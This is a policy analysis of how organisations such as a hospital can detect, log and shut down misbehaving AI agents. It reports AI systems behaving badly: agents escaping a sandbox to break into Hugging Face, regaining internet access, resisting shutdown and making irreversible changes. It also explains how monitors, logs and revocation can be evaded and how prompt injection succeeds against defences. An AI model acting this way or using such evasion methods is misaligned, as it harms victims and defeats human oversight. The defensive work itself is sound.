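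If the letter gets through, the agent will ask to send an email, and a rule can block that request. The program that runs the agent's tools checks each request against a list of permitted actions. This agent is allowed to read letters and book appointments, but not to send email. Rules like this work however persuasive the letter is, but they can't stop the agent from misusing a permitted action, such as by booking invented patients into every slot on Monday.

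A comparison with the agent's usual behaviour might catch the invented patients. If the agent normally makes one booking per letter, 40 bookings from a single letter should raise an alarm. But a new agent has no history to compare with, and a legitimate update can suddenly change how an agent behaves. A thief could also stay within the normal range by taking only 20 extra letters a day, which would still yield 7,300 in a year.

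The hospital can also inspect data leaving its network for patient numbers, unfamiliar destinations or unusually large transfers. This works poorly for the scheduling agent because the agent runs on the supplier's computers. Letters leave the hospital whenever the agent does its job, and the hospital cannot see where the supplier's computers send them next. The hospital would have to require the supplier to check where they go.

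Using a second AI model as a monitor is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The second model reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. It can detect that an email has nothing to do with booking appointments, even if nobody wrote a rule about email. But frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026).

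### Tests of prompt injection defences

Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings in which an agent handles email, banking, travel or workplace chat. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases (*CommandSans*, 2025). Researchers measure how often the agent does what the attacker wanted and how many ordinary tasks it still completes with the defence on. *AgentVisor* (2026) adds a third measure, how often the agent finishes the user's task despite an attack. That would matter to the hospital, because a patient still needs an appointment even if someone has tampered with their letter.

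A filter can reduce an agent's success on ordinary tasks by more than it reduces the success of attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a test of DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent Chinese model, with a filter called PIGuard. Without the filter, fewer than 10% of a fixed set of attacks succeeded. With it, none did, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The researchers then generated new attacks against the filtered agent, and 8.2% of these succeeded (13.2% in the banking tasks), a higher overall rate than for the fixed attacks without the filter.

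A hospital would not accept an agent that fails at almost half its work. An 8.2% risk is also significant when an attacker can keep trying. If each letter independently had that chance of success, ten letters would give the attacker a 57% chance of succeeding at least once.

The same researchers found that users can reduce the risk more simply by giving the agent specific instructions. In banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when users left the agent the most freedom and 13.9% when they specified the task fully. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the other settings generally showed the same pattern. The hospital should therefore tell its agent to "book this patient's first free cardiology appointment" rather than "deal with this letter".

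Rules did better than the filter in *LivePI* (2026), which tested OpenClaw agents with access to things like email accounts, private information and cryptocurrency wallets. No attacks succeeded when the researchers checked the agents' actions against a set of standard rules and seven they wrote for these settings. In a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the defence sent 0.89% of cases for review and blocked 0.11%. These are presumably shares of actions, since one task would be 0.8% of the total.

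The researchers conclude that the defence "adds little friction", but at 100,000 actions a day it would lead to 890 reviews and 110 blocked actions. The perfect score is also less impressive because the researchers wrote the seven rules for the same settings they attacked. A hospital would have to foresee its own dangers, which is feasible for a scheduling agent with two jobs but much harder for a general assistant.

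Combining defences can help. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested seven models that answered questions using retrieved documents. Filtering alone cut the share of successful attacks from 73.2% to 41.0%. Adding guardrails reduced it to 23.4%, and adding a third layer reduced it to 8.7%. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, which are now very old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Several layers probably still work better than one, as long as they don't all miss the same attacks.

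Buyers also need to know how a test defines success. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which presents a monitor called Argus, counts an attack as successful if it does its damage, even if Argus raises an alarm afterwards. That would be a good rule for NIST to adopt. But the paper also counts it as a successful defence when the agent itself refuses the planted instruction, so a monitor that did nothing would have scored over 90% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro against the fixed attacks. Buyers should therefore ask how well the agent resists the same attacks without the monitor.

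Argus's false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that trigger an alarm, and a run can include many actions. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of actions, it will raise a false alarm in nearly 10% of harmless 20-action runs. A supplier could quote either 0.5% or 10% for the same product.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a large hospital group's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, so each day it will catch 9 harmful actions and flag about 500 harmless ones. Only about one in 57 alarms will be real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will spend about 42 hours a day checking them, which would take more than five people working eight-hour shifts.

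The table shows how different improvements would change the result.

| Change | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9 | 2% |
| Catch every harmful action | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Wrongly flag 0.05% instead of 0.5% | 50 | 9 | 15% |
| Check only the 2,000 riskiest actions | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| Require a second, independent detector to agree | 2 or 3 | 8 | 76% |

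Even a detector that catches every harmful action would barely reduce the work, because nearly all of it comes from harmless actions. Checking only the 2,000 riskiest actions reduces it a great deal, but the table's figures are based on all 10 harmful actions being among them. The hospital could check only actions that send data outside, delete records or change permissions, but it would then miss harm that starts with something less obvious, such as an agent reading a file of passwords.

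Two detectors are rarely as independent as assumed in the last row. If both were trained on similar data, the same unusual letter might cause errors in both. A rule about permitted actions and a check on outgoing data have less in common, so an action that sets off both deserves attention first.

Grouping alarms by agent takes very little effort. If the group has 200 agents, each will cause two or three false alarms on an average day. A hijacked agent responsible for all nine real alarms would stand out, and staff could review its whole day's work at once. Grouping works because an attack usually takes many actions. It would not help with a single disastrous action, such as deleting a database, which a rule should block.

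### The Cathedral intrusion

Even a correct alarm helps little if it comes after the data has been taken. On 26 October, Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral ran the test under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for security flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

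Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of its systems, but said they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company's monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic also said it cut off access the same day.

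Neither company's account gives the delay between the agents' first entry and the first alarm. The 12 hours is how long the agents took to find a way in, and "the same day" could mean 20 minutes or 20 hours. An agent copying one record a second would copy 1,200 records in 20 minutes and 72,000 in 20 hours. Anthropic says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it tried the other companies' products. If so, the failed attempts may have offered an earlier warning.

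The companies also disagree about how serious the intrusion was. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the Washington Post's story, reports that the exposed systems held some business contacts and basic user account records. Cathedral said the findings were a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accused it of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept data access to an absolute minimum.

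Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from an alarming result, while Anthropic has an interest in playing it down. The most useful opinion comes from Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. He said the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though many companies have the same difficulty.

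Anthropic still did better than the two organisations that had not noticed Claude's break-ins during tests. A security team could also use the harmless agents it plants to check its inventory to measure how long an alarm takes to reach a person. One of these agents could break a rule at a random time, perhaps at night or on a weekend.

### A log that exposes changes

After an intrusion, investigators need a record they can trust. In a tamper-evident log, each entry has a hash calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash. A toy version starts with a hash of 0. For each new entry, it multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the number in the entry and keeps the last two digits.

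| Entry | Original calculation | Stored hash | Calculation after "40" becomes "4" | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read 12 letters | 0 × 3 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 0 × 3 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Copied 40 letters | 12 × 3 + 40 = 76 | 76 | 12 × 3 + 4 = 40 | 40 |
| Booked 9 appointments | 76 × 3 + 9 = 237 | 37 | 40 × 3 + 9 = 129 | 29 |

Someone who wants to hide the copying changes 40 to 4 in the second entry. An investigator who recalculates that entry's hash gets 40 instead of the stored 76, and the third hash no longer matches either.

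The toy version is easy to cheat because changing 40 to 140 gives 176, which also ends in 76. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which covers every character of the entry and produces a number up to 78 digits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two entries with the same SHA-256 hash.

An intruder who controls the machine could still change the second entry and recalculate all the hashes after it. To detect this, the hospital can send the latest hash to another organisation every minute. The last hash in the intruder's version would be 29, but the outside copy would be 37. The intruder could then make undetected changes only to entries added since the last hash was sent.

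The matching hashes prove that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries since that copy was made, but the log may still be incomplete. If an intruder switches off logging before copying the letters, the log will have no record of the copying. The hospital can make such gaps visible by having the logging software add an entry every minute even when nothing happens, but an action that bypasses the software would still go unrecorded.

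Hashes also cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. If the supplier's software records that the agent copied one letter when it copied 40, the hashes will protect the false number just as they would the true one. The records server has to send each letter the agent copies, so the hospital should keep its own log there and compare it with the supplier's. Anyone trying to hide the copying would then have to falsify both logs.

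### Which actions are worth recording

A law or standard could keep logs shorter by requiring them only for "material" actions. NIST would then have to define "material". An obvious definition would cover actions that are hard to undo or that affect someone outside the organisation, such as sending data, spending money, deleting records, changing permissions or starting another agent.

That definition would leave out reading, which is most of what a data thief does. Reading 5,000 referral letters is unusual even though reading one is routine, and the log can show the total only if it records each reading. The log should also include requests that a rule blocked, since repeated refusals may be the first sign that someone has hijacked an agent. Hugging Face could reconstruct July's attack in detail because its logs held thousands of small actions, many of which might not have seemed material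 on their own. A better compromise might be to log every action in one line and keep a full record of the serious ones, including what the agent had just read.

The people who need a log may not have access to it. In a letter published by his office, Rep. Casar told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had not released the logs he had requested about its models' break-ins. Anthropic has reasons to be careful with such records, which could contain other organisations' data or details of security flaws. But the hospital would also have to rely on another organisation for evidence if only its supplier had a log of the scheduling agent's work. Its contract should give it a copy, or at least a right to inspect the log after an incident.

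### Staff privacy

An agent that works under a nurse's login is hard to monitor without also monitoring the nurse. The federal Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting electronic messages in transit, but it makes an exception when one party consents. Employers usually get this consent through a policy that staff accept when they start. The Stored Communications Act generally lets an employer read messages stored on a system it provides, but gives it no right to enter an employee's private email account. A hospital that decrypts all its traffic to look for agents could easily capture private messages.

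State laws can be stricter. California requires everyone in a confidential communication to consent, and a hospital's staff policy doesn't provide consent from patients who write to it. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. The law exempts some processes that protect computer systems without targeting a particular person. That exemption may cover a filter that scans all incoming mail for planted instructions, but it would be much harder to claim if the hospital recorded one nurse's typing to find out whether he was using an agent.

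Federal agencies must also follow the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches by the government. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a police department's search of messages on an officer's work pager because the search had a work-related purpose and was not excessive. An agency that uses its agent logs only for security would have a stronger legal defence than one that also uses them to check how hard its staff work.

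The simplest protection is to give each agent its own account. The hospital could then monitor the scheduling agent closely and keep ordinary security checks on staff accounts.

Hashing can also limit what the logs contain. An entry could hold the hash of a referral letter instead of the letter. In a dispute, the hospital could check the original letter against the hash, but someone who stole the log would not get the patient's medical history. The hospital could also delete the letter later without breaking the log's hash chain.

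AI developers can also keep less data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that automatically monitors business customers' activity for misuse without retaining their data. This protects privacy, but it makes the customer's own log more important, because the developer may have no copy of the conversation to consult after an incident.

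### What the records would cost

Storing short entries is cheap. If each takes up two kilobytes, 100,000 actions a day produce 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. If the hospital group instead kept a full record of each action, including everything the agent read, at 200 kilobytes per action, it would have 7.3 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of $3 per gigabyte for a service that makes logs searchable, the short entries would cost about $220 a year and the full records about $22,000.

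The price also depends on how long the records must be kept. In a 2021 memorandum, the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep many kinds of log searchable for 12 months and then in cheaper storage for another 18. Similar periods would make sense for records of AI agents' activity, because a theft of 20 letters a day could take months to notice.

Staff time would cost far more than storage. At $60 an hour, spending five minutes on each of 509 alarms a day would cost over $900,000 a year. A large hospital group might afford that, but a small hospital could not and would probably have to share a monitoring service or restrict its agents so tightly that few of their actions need checking.

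## How can a dangerous agent be stopped?

Suppose an alarm is real, and the hospital's scheduling agent is opening hundreds of referral letters it has no reason to read. The hospital can refuse the agent's requests, but the agent runs on the supplier's computers and uses another company's model. The hospital would need both companies' help to switch it off completely.

### Seven ways to stop an agent

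The table runs from the narrowest step to the widest. The times are rough and assume that someone has already decided to act.

| Step | Who can take it | How fast | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny one action | Owner of the system, or the agent's operator | At once, if a rule exists | The agent, which can try something else |
| Revoke its credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds to hours | The agent, copied data and any other credentials |
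| End its process | Whoever runs the machine | Seconds | Other agents it started, and tasks set to restart it |
| Isolate the machine | Owner of the machine | Seconds to minutes | Copies on other machines |
| Block its traffic | Owner of the network | Minutes | The agent, and routes the block does not cover |
| Suspend its account | AI provider | Minutes, once the provider agrees | Other accounts and other companies' models |
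| Shut the model down | Developer | Minutes to hours | Downloaded copies of the model |

An agent that is denied access often looks for another way in. If the records server refuses its request for a letter, it might look for a copy in the billing system. Revoking its credentials locks it out of every system that accepted them, but does nothing about letters it has already copied.

Only the supplier can end the scheduling agent's process, so the hospital needs a phone number for the supplier that someone answers at night. The contractor's coding agent runs on her laptop, but it may have started programs on the hospital's server that keep running after she closes the laptop. The hospital can end those programs itself, and it should also look for scheduled jobs that would restart them.

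Isolating a machine cuts its network connections but leaves it switched on, so investigators can still examine its memory. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends saving a copy of the agent's working environment and freezing its queue of waiting tasks, which other software might otherwise carry out after the agent has stopped.

A firewall can stop an agent on a hospital computer from planning its next step by blocking traffic to the provider of its cloud model, though staff who use the same provider also lose access. This doesn't work if the agent's model runs on the same computer.

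Suspending the agent's account with its AI provider works wherever the agent is running, so it is the most useful step against an agent outside the hospital's network, but the hospital must first identify the provider.

If a developer shut down a whole model, harmless agents at other hospitals would stop too. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that to use the "switch", a company would disable or throttle several technical processes, so the government would still depend on the company's cooperation. The AI Kill Switch Act's fines would give a company a strong reason to cooperate, but its own engineers would have to carry out the order. Models have resisted shutdown, according to Semafor, so the controls should work without the model's cooperation.

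The hospital can take the table's steps in a different order. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends first revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic and isolating the affected machines, because these steps work even before investigators know what went wrong. The hospital could do its part within minutes while someone calls the supplier.

### How many actions a token allows

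How quickly revocation works depends on how the hospital's systems check credentials. An agent often holds an access token, which it sends to the records server with each request, and a refresh token, which it uses to get a new access token from the sign-in service when the old one expires. If the hospital cancels only the refresh token, the agent cannot renew its access. But the records server will keep accepting the current access token until it expires if the server checks only the signature and expiry time, without checking with the sign-in service for changes.

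Suppose the agent acts every two seconds and its access token is valid for another 60 minutes. At 30 actions a minute, it can take 60 × 30 = 1,800 more actions. If each action opens one letter, it could read 1,800 letters after the hospital thought it had cut the agent off.

| How the hospital controls access | Most actions after cut-off |
|---|---|
| Blocks renewal of a token with 60 minutes left | 1,800 |
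| Blocks renewal of 5-minute tokens | 150 |
| Blocks renewal of 1-minute tokens | 30 |
| Checks with the sign-in service, reusing each answer for 10 seconds | 5 |
| Checks with the sign-in service on every request | None, except a request already under way |

The figures for short tokens assume the worst case, in which the agent renewed its token just before the cut-off. On average, half the token's life would remain, so a five-minute token would allow about 75 actions. The figures also assume an action every two seconds, which is fast. *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* (Rutherford, 2026) reports that Hugging Face cut off its attackers after four and a half days and more than 17,600 actions, which works out to about one every 22 seconds. At that pace, the 60-minute token would allow about 160 actions.

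Short-lived tokens put little load on the sign-in service. An agent with five-minute tokens has to renew them 288 times a day, so 200 agents would need about 58,000 renewals a day. Checking every request adds more load. If all 200 agents acted every two seconds, the service would have to answer 100 checks a second. Many services could handle that, but an outage would then stop every agent in the hospital. A reasonable compromise is to check every request to export or delete data and rely on short-lived tokens for the rest.

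The government guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) warns that attackers can exploit a "stale 'allow' decision" when a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up. It recommends credentials that expire when a job ends and a fresh check of identity and permission for each request. CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote the guidance, and CISA (2026) released it in the United States on 1 May. The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum time for a revocation to take effect.

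Faster revocation cannprevent what an agent does before someone decides to revoke its access. If nobody reads the alarm for 20 minutes, an agent that takes 30 actions a minute will take 600 in that time, however short-lived its tokens are. Counting actions can also understate the danger, since a single request might export the whole database.

*Optional Traps* (2026) tested automatic revocation. The researchers set a group of agents to attack a server and left a bait credential for them to find. The server revoked an agent's access as soon as the agent used the bait. Three agents lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the server offered them the bait, and the server refused all 58 of their later requests. Each agent had its own signed identity, so the others kept their access.

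Those seconds mostly measure how long the agents took to try the bait, and an agent that ignored it would not have triggered the revocation. The test also provides little evidence of how much data revocation protects, because all 90 of the agents' attempts to export data went to an address that did not exist.

### Child agents, shared accounts and distant copies

If the contractor's coding agent has started ten others, ending its process may leave all ten running. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that cancelling an agent's authority should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of the agents it started. A copied credential would also stop working once the system that checks it received the cancellation. To do this, the hospital needs a record of which agent passed access to which. The joint guidance therefore advises organisations to forbid agents from delegating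 access without approval unless the grant has an expiry time and a recorded history.

Cancelling derived credentials does not affect credentials an agent has found elsewhere, such as the 14 that OpenAI's agents took from a public dataset. An agent can also regain access after revocation if the way in stays open, as OpenAI found in July when its agents got back onto the internet.

Staff hesitate to disable an account that an agent shares with a person or another program. Suppose the scheduling agent uses the same account as the program that sends laboratory results to the wards. Disabling the account would stop both, and a manager might reasonably wait for more evidence before delaying the results. Similarly, disabling the login used by the nurse's browser agent would lock him out of patients' records in the middle of a shift. Giving each agent its own account lets staff cut off the agent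 without stopping other programs or locking people out.

A hostile agent on a rented server is harder to stop. The hospital can block its internet address, but the operator can move the agent to another within minutes. The hospital can also ask the company that rents out the server to switch it off, but the company may refuse. If a criminal runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, neither the developer nor a cloud company can stop it. Police might seize the machine, but that could take months and may be impossible abroad.

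*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers more extreme cases, in which an AI system spreads beyond anyone's control. It recommends targeting the infrastructure the system needs, to keep it from operating freely even if it survives. Governments and cloud companies could attempt this, but a hospital could not. The paper also considers cases in which nobody can regain control and the only useful measure is to make society more resilient beforehand. A hospital can apply the same idea on a small scale by keeping a backup that cannot be accessed with any agent's credentials.

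### Getting back to normal

Stopping an agent does not undo its work. In the gym-booking incident in August, the agent removed another customer from the waiting list and could not reverse the change (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). The hospital would have to find and cancel any invented appointments, and it could not recall letters sent to a thief.

The problem can also return when the agent is restarted. If a planted instruction is stored in the agent's memory, replacing the model does not remove it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* lists plug-ins, start-up instructions and stored summaries among the other places where the instruction could survive. It recommends rebuilding each of these from a protected copy known to be good, then replacing the credentials and restoring access in stages.

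Parts of the response could be automated. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects incidents, contains them, recovers from them and prevents repeats. It is built into the software loop that runs an agent, so it could respond between one action and the next. But it protects only against agents whose operators install it, and an agent that took control of its machine might be able to disable it.

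Meanwhile, someone has to do the agent's job. If the scheduling agent handles 300 letters a day and a person needs six minutes for each, the hospital needs 30 hours of work a day, or about four people. It could probably manage that for a week. The hospital might instead reduce the agent's access, for example by letting it open only letters that arrived that day.

An abrupt stop can be dangerous at a water utility. If someone stops an agent that has opened a valve but not yet closed it, the valve stays open. The equipment should return to a safe setting when it stops receiving signals from the agent, and staff should practise running it by hand. Workers in two New Jersey towns had to run equipment by hand this summer. The joint guidance recommends fail-safe defaults and ways of restoring an earlier version of an agent. It also advises using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive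 data, which would rule out controlling valves and arguably reading referral letters.

### Automatic cut-off or human approval

A program can suspend an agent within seconds, while a person may take anywhere from ten minutes to all night. An agent that acts every two seconds can take 300 actions in ten minutes and 14,400 in eight hours. The case for automatic cut-off is strongest when the agent is fast and its actions are hard to reverse.

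Although most alarms are false, suspending an agent before a person reviews the alarm can still be worthwhile if each mistake costs little. Suppose one alarm in 50 is real, and waiting ten minutes for a person would let a thief take 300 letters at a cost of $100 each. Suspending the agent at once would save $30,000 in the real case, or an average of $600 per alarm, so it makes sense as long as a mistaken suspension costs less than about $612. Losing a scheduling agent for ten minutes would probably cost far less than that, but losing a program that controls a treatment plant could cost far more.

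Attackers can also exploit automatic cut-off. Someone who wanted to disrupt the hospital could send it letters designed to set off the alarm, and the hospital would switch off its own agent. Legitimate agents can set off the alarm too. In *Optional Traps*, one such agent already had the correct key but chose the bait credential, and the server revoked its access.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026) advises that automatic responses should be "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible". Pausing one agent's exports for ten minutes meets that test, but deleting the agent and its memory does not. People would still decide on actions that are hard to reverse. The joint guidance calls for human approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, and recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval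 is necessary.

The hospital would also have to decide what happens if nobody responds to a pause. Exports could stay blocked until morning with little harm. A pause in booking urgent cancer appointments should alert staff who can book them by hand, even at night.

### Why a victim may not hack back

A hospital may block an agent from the hospital's systems, but it may not break into the computer the agent is running on. Lawfare describes a traditional "hack back" as a victim retaliating by penetrating the attacker's systems. The main obstacle to hacking back is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 federal law against hacking.

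The Act's text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. It is also a crime to knowingly send a command and thereby intentionally cause unauthorised damage, which includes impairing a program's availability. Shutting down an agent on its operator's server would fit that description even if the agent was stealing from the hospital at the time. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but has no similar exemption for victims.

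Victims who retaliate may hit the wrong party, because they often cannot tell who owns the machine attacking them. OpenAI's agents, for example, ran code on Hugging Face's servers. If they had used those servers to attack a hospital, the hospital might have retaliated against Hugging Face.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a lawful way to reach an agent on another company's computers. It lets a private organisation take defensive measures on its own systems, or on another organisation's with written consent, as WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) explains. The hospital could ask for that consent in its contract with the supplier, along with a control that stops the scheduling agent directly.

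*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps the 2015 law's liability protections in force only until 11 December, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them to 2035. If the protections lapsed, the hospital could still block agents from its own systems, but it would have less protection from liability when it monitored its network or shared warnings with others.

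### When an agent breaks in by itself

If a person had done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, prosecutors would have a strong case. Paul Ohm told the Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a criminal indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Prosecution is harder here because the offence must be committed "intentionally". Johnson (2026) writes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face or knew about the attack until a week after it ended.

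Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current Act. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) also reports that some legal experts think any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, disagrees, arguing that after several such incidents, a developer can no longer say it did not know its agents could do this.

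Kajunju's argument is better suited to proving carelessness than intent. A developer may know that agents sometimes escape but not intend any particular break-in. The Act makes it an offence to recklessly cause damage, but the access that led to the damage must still be intentional.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled many computers. The court ruled that it was enough that he had meant the program to enter computers without permission, even if he had not meant to harm them. The case would help prosecutors less against OpenAI, which meant its agents to stay in a sandbox, than against a company that discovered its agent inside someone else's network and left it running.

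A ruling in August made it harder to use the Act against companies whose agents act for customers. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* (Judge Smith, 2026), an appeals court reversed a lower court's decision to bar Perplexity's AI browser from Amazon's site while Amazon's lawsuit continued. The appeals court reasoned that the Act "contemplates access by a person" and that the agent is a tool (Ballard Spahr, 2026). It found that the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers, partly because the software sent information through the customer's own device.

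The ruling does not settle whether a company could be liable when an agent attacks someone on its own. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raised that question the day before the ruling. If the agent is only a tool, a court has to find the person who used it. In the Hugging Face case there was no customer, and OpenAI was using the agents itself for a purpose other than the attack. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that website owners may still have claims under contract or tort law.

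Hawley and Murphy's bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). Bailey doubts that amending the Act would help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology. But Congress could avoid that objection by making it an offence to recklessly release any software that breaks into computers, whether or not it uses AI.

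Victims can already sue under the Act in some cases, such as when they lose at least $5,000 within a year or when an intrusion interferes with medical care. They have two years to sue. But they still have to show a violation, and the Act bars suits over the negligent design of software, so a negligence claim under ordinary state law looks more promising. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that the victim would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared such a company to a tiger's owner who leaves the cage unlocked. Kajunju's point about repeated incidents is strong here, because each one makes the next easier to foresee.

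### Who pays for a wrongful shutdown

Suppose the hospital suspends the scheduling agent for two days over a false alarm. The supplier, which charges for each booking, might claim its lost fees under the contract. A patient whose urgent appointment disappeared might sue the hospital for negligence, arguing that it should have had staff ready to take over. The hospital might blame the company whose detector raised the alarm.

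The 2015 law would be of limited help. It permits organisations to monitor their systems, share warnings and take defensive measures, but it protects them from liability only for monitoring and sharing, according to WilmerHale's *Congress Enacts Major Cybersecurity Legislation*. The hospital could therefore have the right to cut off the agent and still be liable for damages if it did so badly.

An AI provider's terms of service probably allow it to suspend a customer because a stranger has complained, but a mistaken suspension could shut down an innocent company's business for a day. If the provider demands too much proof, though, a real attack will continue while the victim gathers it. A short suspension that lapses unless the victim supplies evidence would limit the harm from both mistakes.

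The hospital can settle much of this in advance. Its contract with the supplier could let it suspend the agent for up to 24 hours on reasonable suspicion without owing fees, and require the supplier to answer an emergency call within 15 minutes. The contract would not bind patients, so the hospital would still need people who can book appointments.

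## Would standards and purchasing rules change what firms and agencies do?

A hospital can ask one supplier for an emergency number and the right to suspend an agent, but it would struggle to get the same terms from 200 suppliers. The Stop Rogue AI Act would use a common standard, backed by the government's buying power, to make such terms normal. NIST and CISA have already started parts of this work without a new law, and the government has tried the same approach with other technologies.

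### What NIST has published so far

In January NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents (docket NIST-2025-0035). It said the replies could inform technical guidelines and ways of measuring agents' security (Federal Register, 2026). Wallsten and Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report that most respondents saw agents as a new kind of security threat and thought existing security practices would need adapting. The roles for government that Riggs and colleagues mention are guidance, information-sharing and promoting standards, none of which would force anyone to act.

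The AI Agent Standards Initiative, which NIST launched in February, takes the same approach. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines, while industry leads the writing of standards.

NIST's project on agent identity is more practical. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) plan to build a working example in NIST's laboratories from commercial products and publish a guide to it. They propose to cover agents that help with office work, security and software development, but at first to leave out outside agents from untrusted sources. Starting with a company's own agents is sensible because the company controls their accounts, but banks and Hugging Face had trouble with the outside agents that the project leaves out. The bill's requirement for an inventory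 of all agents would push NIST to address these too, which is harder.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post about the project, warns that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A standard that required human approval for every action could therefore make agents less safe. In September NIST (2026) finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens from theft and misuse. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October, and in November NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

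The most specific advice came after the summer's break-ins. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order of 29 September told agencies to use that term for AI. The guidance advises developers to let agents contact only approved network addresses where possible, to expect agents to find and exploit security mistakes often, and to strengthen containment before restarting agents after an incident. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company resumed testing.

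These practices fit the Hugging Face attack better than anything in the Stop Rogue AI Act, and they would require real changes. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor the models they test, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). The guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone, but developers can ignore the warning without breaking any rule.

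None of these documents sets out how an organisation should find the agents on its network, which is the first thing the bill calls for.

### Rules that already bind agencies

Federal agencies must already protect their systems with controls from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53. One requires an inventory of a system's components, and others cover access and logging. NIST could therefore reach every agency quickly by explaining how these controls apply to agents. It has proposed to do so in overlays, documents that adapt the catalogue to a particular technology. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* lists one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. Both were still proposals in October, 14 months after NIST published the concept paper.

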